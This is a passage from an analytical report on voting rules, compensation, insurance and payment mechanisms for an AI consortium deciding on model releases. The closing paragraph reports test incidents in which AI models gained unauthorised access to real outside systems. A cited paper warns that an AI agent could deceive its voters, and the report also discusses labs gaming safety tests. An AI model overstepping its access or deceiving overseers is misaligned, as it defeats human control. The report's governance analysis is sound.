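The average member's expected gain from a project worth doing is *v*, the largest loss an outvoted member will accept before it breaks the rules is *r*, and the gap between the highest and lowest possible gains is *µ*. With *v* = 10, *r* = 18 and *µ* = 40, the best threshold is 70 percent. If *r* rises to 22, the best threshold rises to 80 percent, because the majority can take more from the others and members compete harder to join it. If instead *µ* rises to 50, the best threshold falls to 56 percent, because a little extra preparation is less likely to get a member into the majority.

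A consortium that controlled its members' access to chips or models would have a large *r*, since members would lose a lot by leaving, so by this argument it should have a high threshold. If a quarter of the benefit of each member's preparation went to the others, as could happen with repairs to widely used software, Harstad would multiply the threshold by three quarters, reducing it from 70 percent to about 53 percent.

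The model has a very large number of members. On a small board, each member would get a larger share of the total benefit from its own preparation, so Harstad's reasoning implies a somewhat higher threshold. The model also includes no cost of making payments beyond the amounts paid.

The most important assumption is that the group cannot contract for preparation directly. An AI consortium might be able to do so. For example, it could pay for repairs to an exposed member's power grid before the release, or fix the member's compensation in advance so that preparing would not reduce it. Either would weaken the case for choosing a threshold to encourage preparation.

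### Cash, equity, access and insurance

Cash paid before the release is the best compensation for lost markets, because the recipient can use it for anything and doesn't have to trust the payer to pay later. But a valuable lab may have little cash to spare. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

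Paying compensation in equity avoids the need for cash. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company is expected to be worth more than $1 trillion, so one percent of its shares would be worth over $10 billion on paper. Equity also works well for a member that loses its market to the model, because the model's success increases both the member's losses and the value of the shares it receives.

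The relationship is reversed for an accident. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a severe AI disaster would probably cause a sharp fall in AI share prices, so a member holding shares as compensation would lose much of that compensation when it needed the money.

Access to the model may have the lowest deadweight cost, since serving one more user mostly takes computing power. Early access could also prevent a loss, because a member exposed to cyberattacks could use the model to find and repair its weaknesses before others exploit them. This depends on the member having enough skilled staff and on the lab not cutting off access later. Wider access to a dangerous model also creates more opportunities for misuse.

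Insurance is the only one of the four that pays according to the actual damage. Suppose a member's expected loss of 30 is a 1 percent chance of losing 3,000. A cash payment of 30 compensates the member on average, but leaves it 30 better off in 99 cases out of 100 and 2,970 worse off in the other. An insurance policy could pay the 3,000 if the disaster happened.

Available insurance is far too small to cover a large disaster. OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance in total. Trout also thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and critical infrastructure failures,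 which are among the harms a state in an AI consortium would fear most.

Insurers may be growing more cautious about AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes them as poised to exclude some or all uses of AI when business policies come up for renewal. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

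AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds to fill part of the gap. Investors would put up money, receive a yearly payment from the lab, and lose their money if a specified disaster occurred. If five labs each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

This protection would be expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that investors lose 2 percent of their money a year on average and charge 10 to 14 percent, so the lab pays five to seven times the expected compensation. Some of the difference rewards investors for taking the risk, so it is not destroyed, but the consortium still loses it. If the difference is counted as a deadweight cost, *d* is 4 to 6, compared with the one sixth that the seven winners could afford. Such insurance makes sense only for members who would pay a great deal to avoid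 an extreme loss.

Members should not rely on the courts to ensure compensation. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic warned it is unclear how existing law applies to AI agents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's main frontier AI law, S.B. 53, does not focus on liability for harm. A consortium that wants reliable compensation would have to write it into its agreement and set the money aside before the release.

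### Harms that no payment can repair

Compensation fails when the damage exceeds what the payer owns. Lawyers call such a payer judgment-proof. If a member has a 1 percent chance of losing 3,000 and the payer has only 500, a promise to cover the whole loss is worth 5 on average, not 30.

Trout thinks the largest technology companies could easily absorb a liability of $20 billion, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller AI companies are less secure because their assets are mostly ideas and software, which are hard to sell after a disaster, and skilled staff, who can leave. But $20 billion is only the limit of what insurers might cover, and a disaster causing $1 trillion in damage would cost fifty times as much.

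If a release leaves a state unable to defend its sovereignty, the state may also be unable to make the other members keep their promises to compensate it. Paying the state in advance would avoid this problem, but it would not restore the state's independence.

Compensation can support the families of people who die, but not the dead themselves. Also, the voting members are governments or companies, which might accept money for a risk that falls on citizens or customers who never agreed to it.

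These limits do not change the formula for the threshold, because compensation never reduced the total loss. But they make the choice of threshold matter more. If the winners can repair only 5 of a member's loss of 30, that member will vote no whatever the winners offer. Unanimity then blocks any release that would impose such a loss on even one member, however much the others would gain, while a lower threshold leaves outvoted members with losses that nobody will fully repair.

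Cautious members behind a veil of ignorance would have reason to choose a higher threshold for these harms, because they could not count on compensation if they ended up in the minority. If they fear an uncompensated loss of 30 as much as a compensable loss of 50, the formula gives a threshold of 50/60, or about 83 percent, which requires eight votes instead of seven.

Trout suggests that governments could act as the insurer of last resort for catastrophes too large to insure, and charge developers a premium based on the risk. If the risk is human extinction, the premium is in effect a tax on taking that risk, and governments could spend the money on safety. An AI consortium could charge a similar fee to the members that profit from a risky release. The fee would give those members a reason to vote against releases whose gains did not cover it, but it would not compensate anyone if the catastrophe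 happened.

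## What changes when only the members know their losses

Suppose six of the nine members would each gain 10 from a release and the other three would each lose 5. The consortium requires unanimity, and the winners must pay each loser whatever it says it will lose. If everyone is honest, the winners pay 15 in total and keep 45, and all nine members vote yes.

Nobody can check the losers' figures, so a member that would lose 5 can claim 30 and threaten a veto if it gets less. If the other two losers are honest, total compensation comes to 40. The winners gain 60, so the release still goes ahead and the member that exaggerated ends up 25 better off. If a second member also claims 30, the total rises to 65, which is more than the winners gain, so they drop a release that would have left the group 45 better off.

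The winners could refuse to pay more than 5 each, but that is risky when they can't tell a bluff from a real loss of 30. They also have a reason to lie, because if they share the bill in proportion to their gains, each pays less by claiming to gain very little.

### Payments that make honesty pay

A group can make honest reporting each member's best choice by charging members for the effect of their reports on everyone else. Each member reports its gain or loss, and the release goes ahead if the total is positive. A member pays only if its report changes the decision, and it pays the amount that the other members lose from the change. Economists call this the pivot mechanism.

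In the example, the honest reports add up to 45, so the release goes ahead. A loser that wanted to stop it would have to claim a loss of more than 50, because the other eight members gain 50 in total. It would then pay 50 to avoid a loss of 5. A member that really stood to lose 60 would willingly pay the 50, and the group would be right to drop the release. No member can do better than by reporting its true figure, whatever the others report.

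The money generally has to leave the group, because if the other eight members shared the 50, they could profit from changing their own reports to make the payment larger. The mechanism also doesn't compensate anyone, so when the release goes ahead, the three losers are still 5 worse off and would veto it if they could.

To win over members with vetoes, the consortium would have to pay them without rewarding exaggeration. Suppose everyone can see who gains and who loses, but not how much. The consortium could then pay each loser the largest loss it could have claimed without stopping the release, because the loser's own claim doesn't affect that amount. In the example, each loser receives 50. Each winner likewise pays the smallest gain it could have reported without stopping the release, which is zero. The consortium therefore owes the losers 150 and collects nothing, for a release worth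 only 45 to the group.

### When members can refuse to take part

No scheme fully solves this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one seller and one buyer who bargain over a single object. In an AI consortium, the seller could be a member with a veto who sells its consent to all the other members acting together.

Their proof assumes that each side knows only its own valuation, that the two valuations are independent, and that each could be anywhere in a known range. The ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. It also assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result, that either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose given its own valuation, and that no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no set of bargaining rules leads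 to a deal in exactly the cases where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Suppose the member's loss and the others' combined gain are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's calculations, even the best rules lead to a release only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 10. About 44 percent of worthwhile releases fail, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only 16 percent of the possible net gains.

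In a simple procedure that does this well, each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, the deal happens at the midpoint. A member that would lose 25 asks for about 26.7. The others would gain 30 but offer only about 23.3, so there is no deal. To make every worthwhile release happen, an outsider would have to contribute about 6.7 each time, which is as much as all the deals are worth on average.

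The result can fail when one of its assumptions doesn't hold. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller values the object at either 1 or 4 and the buyer at either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile deal and no others. A fixed price also works if the buyer's lowest possible valuation is above the seller's highest. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can also trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or their wealth affects their valuations enough. States that fear for their security may well be that risk-averse. But the paper's efficient procedure sometimes uses a lottery when the two sides value the good almost equally, and a government might not accept a lottery over a frontier model.

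For a consortium, the most useful assumption to change is that members can refuse to take part after learning their valuations. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with rules that are efficient and need no subsidy, but under those rules some members who already know their valuations may expect to lose. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) has a similar result for public projects. If people agree to take part before they know their valuations, and the project is worth more on average than it costs, charges for taking part can cover even the worst-case deficit. A consortium could therefore collect money from all nine members when they join and use it later to pay for honest reports. This works only if members stay, and a state that learned the next release would badly damage its security might prefer to leave and forfeit its payment.

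### Why larger groups do worse

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each member's valuation is private and independent of the others'. Under very mild further conditions, the chance that the group reaches an efficient yes falls to zero as the number of members grows. They give an example where this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

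Suppose six members of a consortium would each gain 10 from a release, and everyone knows it. Each of the other three members can veto the release, and each has an 80 percent chance of losing 5 from it and a 20 percent chance of losing 30. The release benefits the group as a whole unless at least two of them lose 30, so if everyone knew the three members' losses, the group would approve it 90 percent of the time.

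When the losses are private, the best possible scheme approves the release 80 percent of the time. If all three claim a loss of 5, the release always goes ahead. If one claims 30, it goes ahead only 75 percent of the time, and the risk of no release and no payment deters false claims. Even so, the winners have to give up all their gains on average, and a member that honestly reports a loss of 5 can expect a net gain of 12.

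With 60 winners and 30 losers, the best scheme approves the release only 31 percent of the time. With 600 winners and 300 losers, it does so less than 0.1 percent of the time, although the release would almost certainly benefit the group.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000) explain why in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*. A false claim hurts the member making it only if it stops a release that member would have profited from. In a large group, one claim hardly ever changes the decision, so exaggerating carries little risk. The winners then have to pay nearly every member as if it would lose 30, and they can't afford to.

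Lehrer and Neeman also allow members to know a good deal about their neighbours' losses, as long as they know little about those of distant members. They assume the outcome depends only on the mix of reports, not on who made them. As the group grows, the outcome stops depending on what members want. Either the group stays close to the status quo, or it forces a change on some members who lose from it. They cite American oil fields, where several owners often pump from the same reservoir. In 1975, more than a century after the discovery of oil in the United States, the owners of as many as 60 percent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent of those in Texas had still not fully combined their operations, despite general agreement that doing so was more efficient.

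Other economists have shown that, in theory, even a slight correlation between members' valuations can make almost any decision rule workable. The organiser offers each member bets on what the others will report, and only an honest member would want to accept them. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this is practical, because the organiser would have to know what each member believes about each of the others.

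The result also depends on costs rising with the size of the group. *Strength in Numbers* (2021) notes that Mailath and Postlewaite let the cost grow in proportion to the number of people, and that the outcome for large groups depends on how fast it grows. If a consortium grew from six winners to ten but still had three losers, the winners could pay each loser 30 and have 10 left over, so exaggeration would cost the winners money but would not stop the release.

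Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, finds a similar problem when a cautious, profit-maximising firm sells a public good. If the cost per person stays the same as the group grows, the firm is likely to provide the good only when nearly everyone values it highly. Such a firm resembles a lab that charges members for a release more than a consortium that tries to maximise its members' total gain.

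In the example above, with a small group of nine members, private information reduced approvals only from 90 to 80 percent. Private information would be a much bigger obstacle to a treaty that gave each of a hundred exposed states a veto.

### When a plain threshold does best

Azrieli and colleagues showed that asking members for the size of their gains and losses adds nothing when nobody can make payments. Drexl and Kleiner, in *Why Voting?*, ask whether payments would change that. They count any money that leaves the group as a loss, and they consider every scheme that meets these requirements:

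- It never needs money from outside, whatever the members report.
- Each member does best to report honestly, whatever the others report.
- The decision doesn't depend on which member made which report, and leaves nothing to chance.
- No member does better by abstaining, given that it still has to live with the group's decision.

They assume that a member's payoff is its gain or loss plus any money it receives. They also assume that members' gains and losses are independent draws from the same distribution, which has a positive density over a range that includes both gains and losses. This distribution, with density *f* and cumulative distribution *F*, must have increasing hazard rates: *f*/(1 − *F*) must never fall as gains get larger, and *f*/*F* must never fall as losses get larger. This roughly means that very large gains and losses must quickly become rare. Uniform, bell-curve and exponential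 distributions all qualify.

Under these conditions, no scheme gives the members a higher expected total than a plain threshold without payments. The best threshold is again *y*/(*y* + *w*), where *y* is the average loss and *w* is the average gain, so the nine-member board should keep its seven-vote rule and use no payments.

Payments don't help because the group can't recover them. A member's refund can't depend on that member's own report, or it would affect what the member says. But whatever eight members report, the ninth could make a report that leaves no single member decisive, and then nobody pays anything. Any refund would then have to come from outside the group, which the rules forbid, so the ninth member's refund has to be zero whatever that member reports.

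Drexl and Kleiner give an example with two members whose valuations are equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3. If everyone knew the valuations, the two could gain a total of 1 on average. Unanimity without payments gives them 0.75. The pivot mechanism always leads to the right decision, but gives them only 0.5 after payments.

The result holds only under certain conditions. With four members, the group can do about 8 percent better than any threshold by giving one member no say and having the other three make their payments to that member. Few members of an AI consortium would volunteer for that position, although the group could choose one at random. If honesty has to be the best policy only when others are honest, the rules of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet lead to the right decision every time without wasting money. The freedom to abstain protects a member much less than a veto would,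 since an outvoted member can still lose 30. If no member may end up worse off, Drexl and Kleiner's analysis implies that unanimity is the best rule.

The condition on hazard rates matters most for AI. If extreme losses are too common for it to hold, payments can be worth the waste, and if hazard rates fall for both gains and losses, the pivot mechanism is the best scheme. Drexl and Kleiner also consider two kinds of proposal, one good for the group on average and one bad, with the same expected number of supporters. In a large enough group, the pivot mechanism then beats every threshold, because the number of votes doesn't reveal which kind a proposal is. Ordinary and dangerous releases could easily fit this case, if the same members object to both but lose far more from the dangerous ones.

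### A fee for a stricter threshold

Aidt and Giovannoni propose two ways to separate ordinary losses from extreme ones without any payments between members. In one of them, the group has a default threshold *m* and a stricter threshold *n*, and the losers can pay a fee to switch from *m* to *n*. The fee should be high enough that they pay it only when the loss is extreme:

fee = *y* × (chance that the share of yes votes falls between *m* and *n*)

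Here *y* is the ordinary loss. The switch changes the result only when support falls between the two thresholds, so the fee equals the average amount a member with an ordinary loss would save by switching. That member gains nothing overall by paying, but a member facing an extreme loss gains a lot.

In the earlier example of the consortium whose best single threshold was six votes, winners always gain 10, and losers lose 10 in 99 percent of releases and 990 in the other 1 percent. If every level of support is equally likely, Aidt and Giovannoni's formulas give a default threshold of about 50 percent, a stricter threshold of 98.5 percent and a fee of about 4.8. On a board of nine, a release would need five votes, or all nine if someone paid the fee. On average, paying the fee would save a member 4.8 if they stood to lose 10 and about 478 if they stood to lose 990.

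Aidt and Giovannoni treat the fee as pure waste, like the effort of collecting signatures for a referendum. The losers pay it every time the loss is extreme, even if the release would have failed anyway, so the method is worthwhile only when extreme losses are fairly rare. In the same example, ordinary releases have to make up at least 34 percent of the total, or at least 67 percent if the extreme loss is only 30.

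The waste would disappear if losers could pay the fee to the winners. Aidt and Giovannoni reject this mainly because it requires an open ballot, which invites vote trading, and because some members can't afford to pay. Members of an AI consortium would probably vote openly anyway, so the first objection is weaker for them. The consortium could also spend the fee on something useful, such as an independent evaluation of the model.

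Differences in wealth are harder to deal with. A fee that a small state can afford may be trivial for a large company, which could demand nine votes whenever it mildly disliked a release. In the model, one representative pays on behalf of all the losers. On a real board, each of three losers might wait for another to pay, and the release could go ahead under the lenient threshold.

### A limited number of vetoes

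Aidt and Giovannoni's other method gives the losers a fixed number of vetoes to use over a series of decisions. In their model, a veto lets a member demand the stricter threshold for free, and on a small board that threshold can mean unanimity. Members have a reason to save their vetoes, because if they use one on a small loss, they may not have one left for a large loss.

Suppose a member faces ten decisions, each with a 20 percent chance of a high loss, and has two vetoes. The chance of having no more than two high-loss decisions is

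0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ + 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ = 0.107 + 0.268 + 0.302 ≈ 0.68

The vetoes therefore cover every high-loss decision about 68 percent of the time. In the other 32 percent, at least one high-loss decision goes to a vote under the lenient threshold. The member also has a 38 percent chance of having a veto to spare and using it on an ordinary decision. A third veto would raise the chance of full coverage to 88 percent, but it would also raise the chance of having a spare veto to 68 percent.

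The method gets more accurate over a longer series, because the number of high-loss decisions gets closer to its average in percentage terms:

| Decisions | Vetoes | Expected high-loss decisions without a veto | As a share of all high-loss decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 100 | 20 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5.0 | 2.5% |

Limited vetoes don't help when there is only one decision. A member who had a veto would always use it, so the group would learn nothing about the size of the loss. Aidt and Giovannoni show that limited vetoes improve on a single threshold with as few as two decisions, and that they approach the ideal result as the number of decisions grows toward infinity.

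Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove a much more general version. Each member reports its preferences on many decisions at once, but has to make each kind of claim as often as everyone expects it to be true. If a quarter of decisions usually matter a lot to a member and favor release, it can say so about only a quarter of them. It then does best to make its claims as truthfully as this limit allows. The gap between the result and full efficiency shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions. (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the paper's definition of approximate honesty and confirmed the main theorem.)

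Linking decisions can even overcome Myerson and Satterthwaite's result. If the same buyer and seller bargain over many objects with independent valuations, they can come close to making every worthwhile trade. Each can still refuse to take part, but only in the series as a whole. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that a trader who could opt out of single trades might do better by lying and then withdrawing from those that turned out badly.

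Aidt and Giovannoni compared the fee and the vetoes over 30 decisions, with ordinary losses equal to gains and every level of support equally likely. The table shows how far each method closes the gap between the best single threshold and the ideal, in which the group can verify the losses.

| Extreme loss compared with ordinary loss | Chance of an extreme loss | Fee | Limited vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
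| 5 times | 1% | 55% | 43% |
| 5 times | 20% | 32% | 74% |
| 5 times | 50% | 0% | 71% |
| 100 times | 1% | 97% | 83% |
| 100 times | 20% | 74% | 75% |
| 100 times | 50% | 23% | 56% |

The fee does best when extreme losses are very rare and very large, and many people think of the danger from frontier models this way. Limited vetoes do better when high losses are common. They also don't depend on anyone's wealth.

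An AI consortium would find it hard to meet the conditions for linking decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that a member's preferences on one decision are independent of its preferences on the next, and that everyone knows how often each preference occurs. But a state with weak cyberdefences might suffer a high loss from every model with strong hacking skills, and would quickly use up its two vetoes for ten decisions. Aidt and Giovannoni also assume that the losers know the size of all ten losses before they use their first veto. Real members would have to guess what the lab will develop next, and might save a veto for a dangerous model that never arrives.

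When one decision could be catastrophic, there is a bigger problem than either assumption. As the series gets longer, the share of high-loss decisions that go without a veto falls, but their expected number rises (see the first table). This is acceptable for lost markets, because good results on other decisions make up for the mistakes. But if a single mistake could end the series, linking the decision to a thousand others doesn't make it safer. A consortium could exempt catastrophic risks from the limit, but then members would have a reason to call every risk catastrophic.

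### Separate markets to authorise and to halt

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) proposes a system for people affected by an AI agent to decide whether it should run. In each period, those who benefit from the agent can put money into an authorisation market, and those it harms can put money into a halt market. The system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Nine people who contribute 4 each therefore count for 324, while one person who contributes 36 counts for 36.

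The agent can start if its support reaches a minimum level and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. It can then keep running as long as its support exceeds the opposition by a second margin, which is no larger than the first. If the group authorises the agent, its chips receive a signed licence for a limited amount of computing, and they stop when the licence runs out. If the group does not authorise it, everyone gets their money back, and early contributors also get a bonus. The company that runs the agent also posts a bond, which pays for harm that an adjudicator confirms. An outside safety assessment can block the agent regardless of the contributions.

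In the original nine-member example, suppose each member contributes its full gain or loss. The six winners count for 360 and the three losers for 270, so the release wins by 90, even though it leaves the group 30 worse off. When the members on each side have equal stakes, a release wins if its share of supporters exceeds √*y*/(√*y* + √*w*). Here that threshold is 63 percent, so six votes are enough, whereas protecting the group would take a threshold of 75 percent.

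Chandra and colleagues give an example with the same pattern, in which five supporters who contribute 4 each defeat one objector who contributes 36. They present it as broad support outweighing wealth. But if the objector contributes 36 because it would lose 36, the group ends up 16 worse off.

The margins could correct some of these mistakes. A starting margin of 100 would block the harmful release but still allow one where the same six members gain 10 and the other three lose only 5, because support would win by 315. But if the second margin were 50, the harmful agent could keep running once it had started. The starting margin would also block useful agents with small stakes. If the gains were 1 and the losses 0.5, support would win by only about 32.

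Unequal wealth weakens the system further. If the three losers stand to lose 30 each but can raise only 10, their opposition counts for 90 instead of 270. Taking square roots reduces a rich member's advantage, because contributing four times as much only doubles the root. But it doesn't help a member that cannot pay. Chandra and colleagues concede that their system only partly corrects for wealth, and that willingness to pay is not the same as welfare.

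Collusion is an even bigger problem, because the same total counts for more when more members contribute it. A supporter who contributes 40 alone counts for 40. If it secretly gives 10 each to three indifferent members, and all four contribute 10, they count for 160. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system verifies that participants are distinct people, and they also leave collusion to outside safeguards. A board of nine known members would have little trouble with fake identities, but secret payments between allies would be hard to detect.

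The system doesn't fully solve the problem of private losses either. Chandra and colleagues prove that members who would lose from the agent never do better by supporting it, but their main theorem on when the agent will run assumes that everyone's gains and losses are common knowledge. They also note that a capable AI agent, unlike an ordinary public project, could persuade or deceive the people who vote on it, and they leave this problem unsolved.

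They recommend the system for agents whose mistakes people can reverse and whose results they can check, such as one that allocates electricity on a city's grid. They consider it a poor fit for general-purpose chatbots and military systems, and would leave catastrophic and irreversible harms to the outside safety assessment.

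## What changes when the lab knows more than the voters

A lab that proposes a release knows the test results and gains if the other members approve. A member that exaggerates its losses may block a good release or collect too much compensation, but a lab that understates a danger can win the votes of the members the release will harm.

Company law deals with a similar conflict. A controlling shareholder owns enough of a company to run it, and may propose a deal between the company and itself, such as buying out the other shareholders. It usually knows better than they do whether the price is fair. Khoo's *Voting Rules and the Price of Peace* models how the voting threshold affects what the controller tells them. The model is not about AI, so the comparison with a lab is an inference.

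### How a higher threshold can increase exaggeration

The controller privately learns the quality of its deal, which is positive if the deal would make the other shareholders better off and negative if it would make them worse off. It then announces a quality, which may be higher than the true one, and the shareholders vote. A higher threshold raises the bar, which is the lowest announced quality that wins enough votes. If the deal passes, the controller takes its gains and the other shareholders may sue. The more the controller exaggerated, the more likely a lawsuit is and the more it costs to settle.

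Controllers whose deals are above the bar tell the truth and win. Those just below it exaggerate their deal's quality by just enough to reach it. Those far below it tell the truth and lose, because the exaggeration they would need would cost them more than the deal is worth.

These numbers illustrate Khoo's formulas and are not estimates for any company or lab. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 200. If the deal passes, the controller gains 10 plus 0.6 for each point of true quality. Each point of exaggeration adds 1.4 in expected legal costs. With the bar at 50, a controller whose deal has a quality of 30 would gain 28, but the 20 points of exaggeration it needs would also cost 28. Controllers with deals between 30 and 50 therefore exaggerate, and those with deals below 30 don't.

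Raising the bar to 80 stops all of these controllers from exaggerating, but those with deals between 51 and 80 now exaggerate. The share of deals that involve exaggeration rises from 6.7 to 9.7 percent, and the total amount of exaggeration more than doubles. The bar rises by 30 points, but the lowest quality at which controllers exaggerate rises by only 21, because a better deal is worth more to the controller and it will tell a bigger lie to get one approved.

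A higher bar can reduce exaggeration if very few deals are good enough to come near it. Nobody knows how many frontier models would fall just short of a stricter safety standard.

Exaggeration doesn't always lead to a bad decision either. In the illustration, every deal above zero helps the other shareholders, so a bar of 50 blocks good deals between 0 and 30. A bar of about 7 would separate all the good deals from the harmful ones, because controllers with deals between 0 and 7 would exaggerate to reach it, while those with harmful deals would find the lie too expensive.

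So voters can correct for exaggeration by setting the bar slightly higher than they need, provided they know how much the controller loses by exaggerating. If it loses nothing, the controller exaggerates whenever it would gain from approval, that is, for any deal better than about −17. A bar of 150 then lets through the same deals as a bar of 7.

That last result depends on voters not working out the controller's strategy, which Khoo assumes throughout. One justification is that many shareholders pay little attention. Retail investors, for example, vote only about 28 to 30 percent of their shares. Nine board members with expert staff should be more suspicious. But if they knew the lab could exaggerate without penalty, they could at most ignore its statement and rely only on their own evidence about the model.

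### A second vote that settles the legal claims

A controller that has exaggerated can try to end the lawsuits by paying shareholders to approve a settlement, which Khoo calls buying peace. The controller pays the most willing shareholders first, so each extra vote costs more. Courts may disregard some of the votes it bought. If they disregard a fifth, the controller needs the support of 62.5 percent of the other shareholders to meet a 50 percent threshold, and about 94 percent to meet a 75 percent threshold. It cannot meet a threshold above 80 percent even if all the other shareholders support the settlement.

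If the original vote and the settlement vote use the same threshold, raising it also increases the penalty for exaggeration. For example, if raising the threshold from 50 to 80 doubles the penalty for each point of exaggeration, from 1.4 to 2.8, exaggeration becomes less common.

| Bar | Cost per point of exaggeration | Deals that involve exaggeration | Share of all deals | Worst deal approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
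| 50 | 1.4 | 30 to 50 | 6.7% | 30 |
| 80 | 1.4 | 51 to 80 | 9.7% | 51 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 63 to 80 | 5.7% | 63 |

The effect reverses only if the cost rises above 2.3. Khoo gives a general condition for cases like this one, where quality is evenly spread. For each point that the bar rises, the tougher settlement vote must add at least 0.6 to the costs of a controller that was only just willing to exaggerate. The controller gains 0.6 from each extra point of quality.

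Linking the two votes also blocks more good deals, as the last column shows. Khoo therefore recommends linking them only where this would deter mostly harmful deals, as he or she judges it would in India, Hong Kong and China. According to Khoo, it would deter mostly useful deals in Japan and the United Kingdom. But Khoo classifies each place by whether its regulators have recently tightened or loosened their rules, and regulators can be wrong about which deals they are deterring.

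### Leaving out the proposer's own votes

A supermajority requirement protects the other shareholders less than it seems to if the controlling shareholder can vote. A controller with 60 percent of the shares needs only another 15 points to reach a 75 percent threshold, which is 37.5 percent of the remaining shares. A "majority of the minority" vote excludes the controller's shares and requires more than half of the rest.

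A supermajority rule on a board can also let a proposal pass without support from most of the members who aren't allied with the lab. If a lab and its allies held five of nine votes, a seven-vote rule would require them to persuade only two of the other four members.

A 2014 court decision in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, gave controllers a reason to accept such votes. Under *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide*, judges would defer to a controller's buyout of the other shareholders if an independent committee had negotiated it and a majority of those shareholders had approved it. A controller that skipped either step risked a much stricter review of the deal's fairness. One well-informed vote could therefore both approve a deal and protect it from later claims, which is how the two votes in Khoo's model are linked.

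Khoo cites a 2021 study by Restrepo, which found that minority-approval conditions became much more common after the decision but that the premiums paid to shareholders did not change significantly. Khoo first treats this as a sign that the conditions changed which controllers exaggerated without reducing how many did, and later as a sign that they deterred deals that were worth little either way. The finding fits both explanations, but it would also fit if the conditions had no effect.

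The other evidence concerns how people behave near a threshold. Bach and Metzger (2019) found a jump at the majority threshold in the distribution of votes on American corporate governance proposals, and Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found that companies' reported earnings cluster just above zero. Both results suggest that managers work hard to clear a threshold. However, managers can win a close vote by lobbying shareholders without misstating anything, and neither result shows that a higher threshold leads to more misstatement.

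In March 2025, Delaware's Senate Bill 21 relaxed the rules for conflicted deals. A controlling shareholder can now get legal protection through either an independent committee or a vote of the disinterested shareholders. Deals that take a company private still need both.

Khoo objects that a committee and a vote do different jobs. The committee stops some bad deals before shareholders see them, while the vote and the threat of lawsuits discourage exaggeration in the rest. A tougher settlement vote makes the committee more valuable, because each exaggerated deal it stops would have led to higher legal costs. The committee also stops some good deals, but the loss from those is the same however tough the later vote is. This argument shows that each safeguard makes the other more useful, but requiring both may not always be best, since together they could still block too many good deals.

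For an AI consortium, the closest equivalent of the committee is an outside evaluator who examines the model before the members vote. By Khoo's reasoning, a lab should not be able to skip the evaluation by accepting a higher voting threshold.

The lab also shouldn't choose the rules alone. In the model, a controller that writes its own rules accepts strict ones only if its share of the benefit exceeds the private gains it gives up. If strict rules made the company's shares worth 100 more in total and cost the controller 40 in private gains, it would accept them only if it owned more than 40 percent of the company. Controllers are therefore less likely to adopt strict rules voluntarily when they have more to gain from weak ones.

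### Where a lab differs from a controlling shareholder

A lab whose model narrowly fails a safety standard has the same temptation as a controller just below the bar. It could rerun a test until the model passes, or attribute a worrying result to a flaw in the test. A consortium should expect this most often when a result is near the pass mark, and should exclude the lab's vote when deciding whether to believe the lab.

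The threat of lawsuits is a weaker deterrent here, because after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue, or no court able to enforce a judgment. If there is an even chance of this in the illustration, the expected cost of exaggeration falls from 2.8 back to 1.4, and raising the threshold from 50 to 80 again makes exaggeration more common. A consortium could instead penalise a false statement as soon as anyone discovers it, whether or not the model has done any harm. This would require that someone outside the lab be able to discover it in time.

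Khoo's controller also knows the true quality of its deal, whereas a lab may be honestly wrong about its model. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup then connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 test records. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic staff found more records in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

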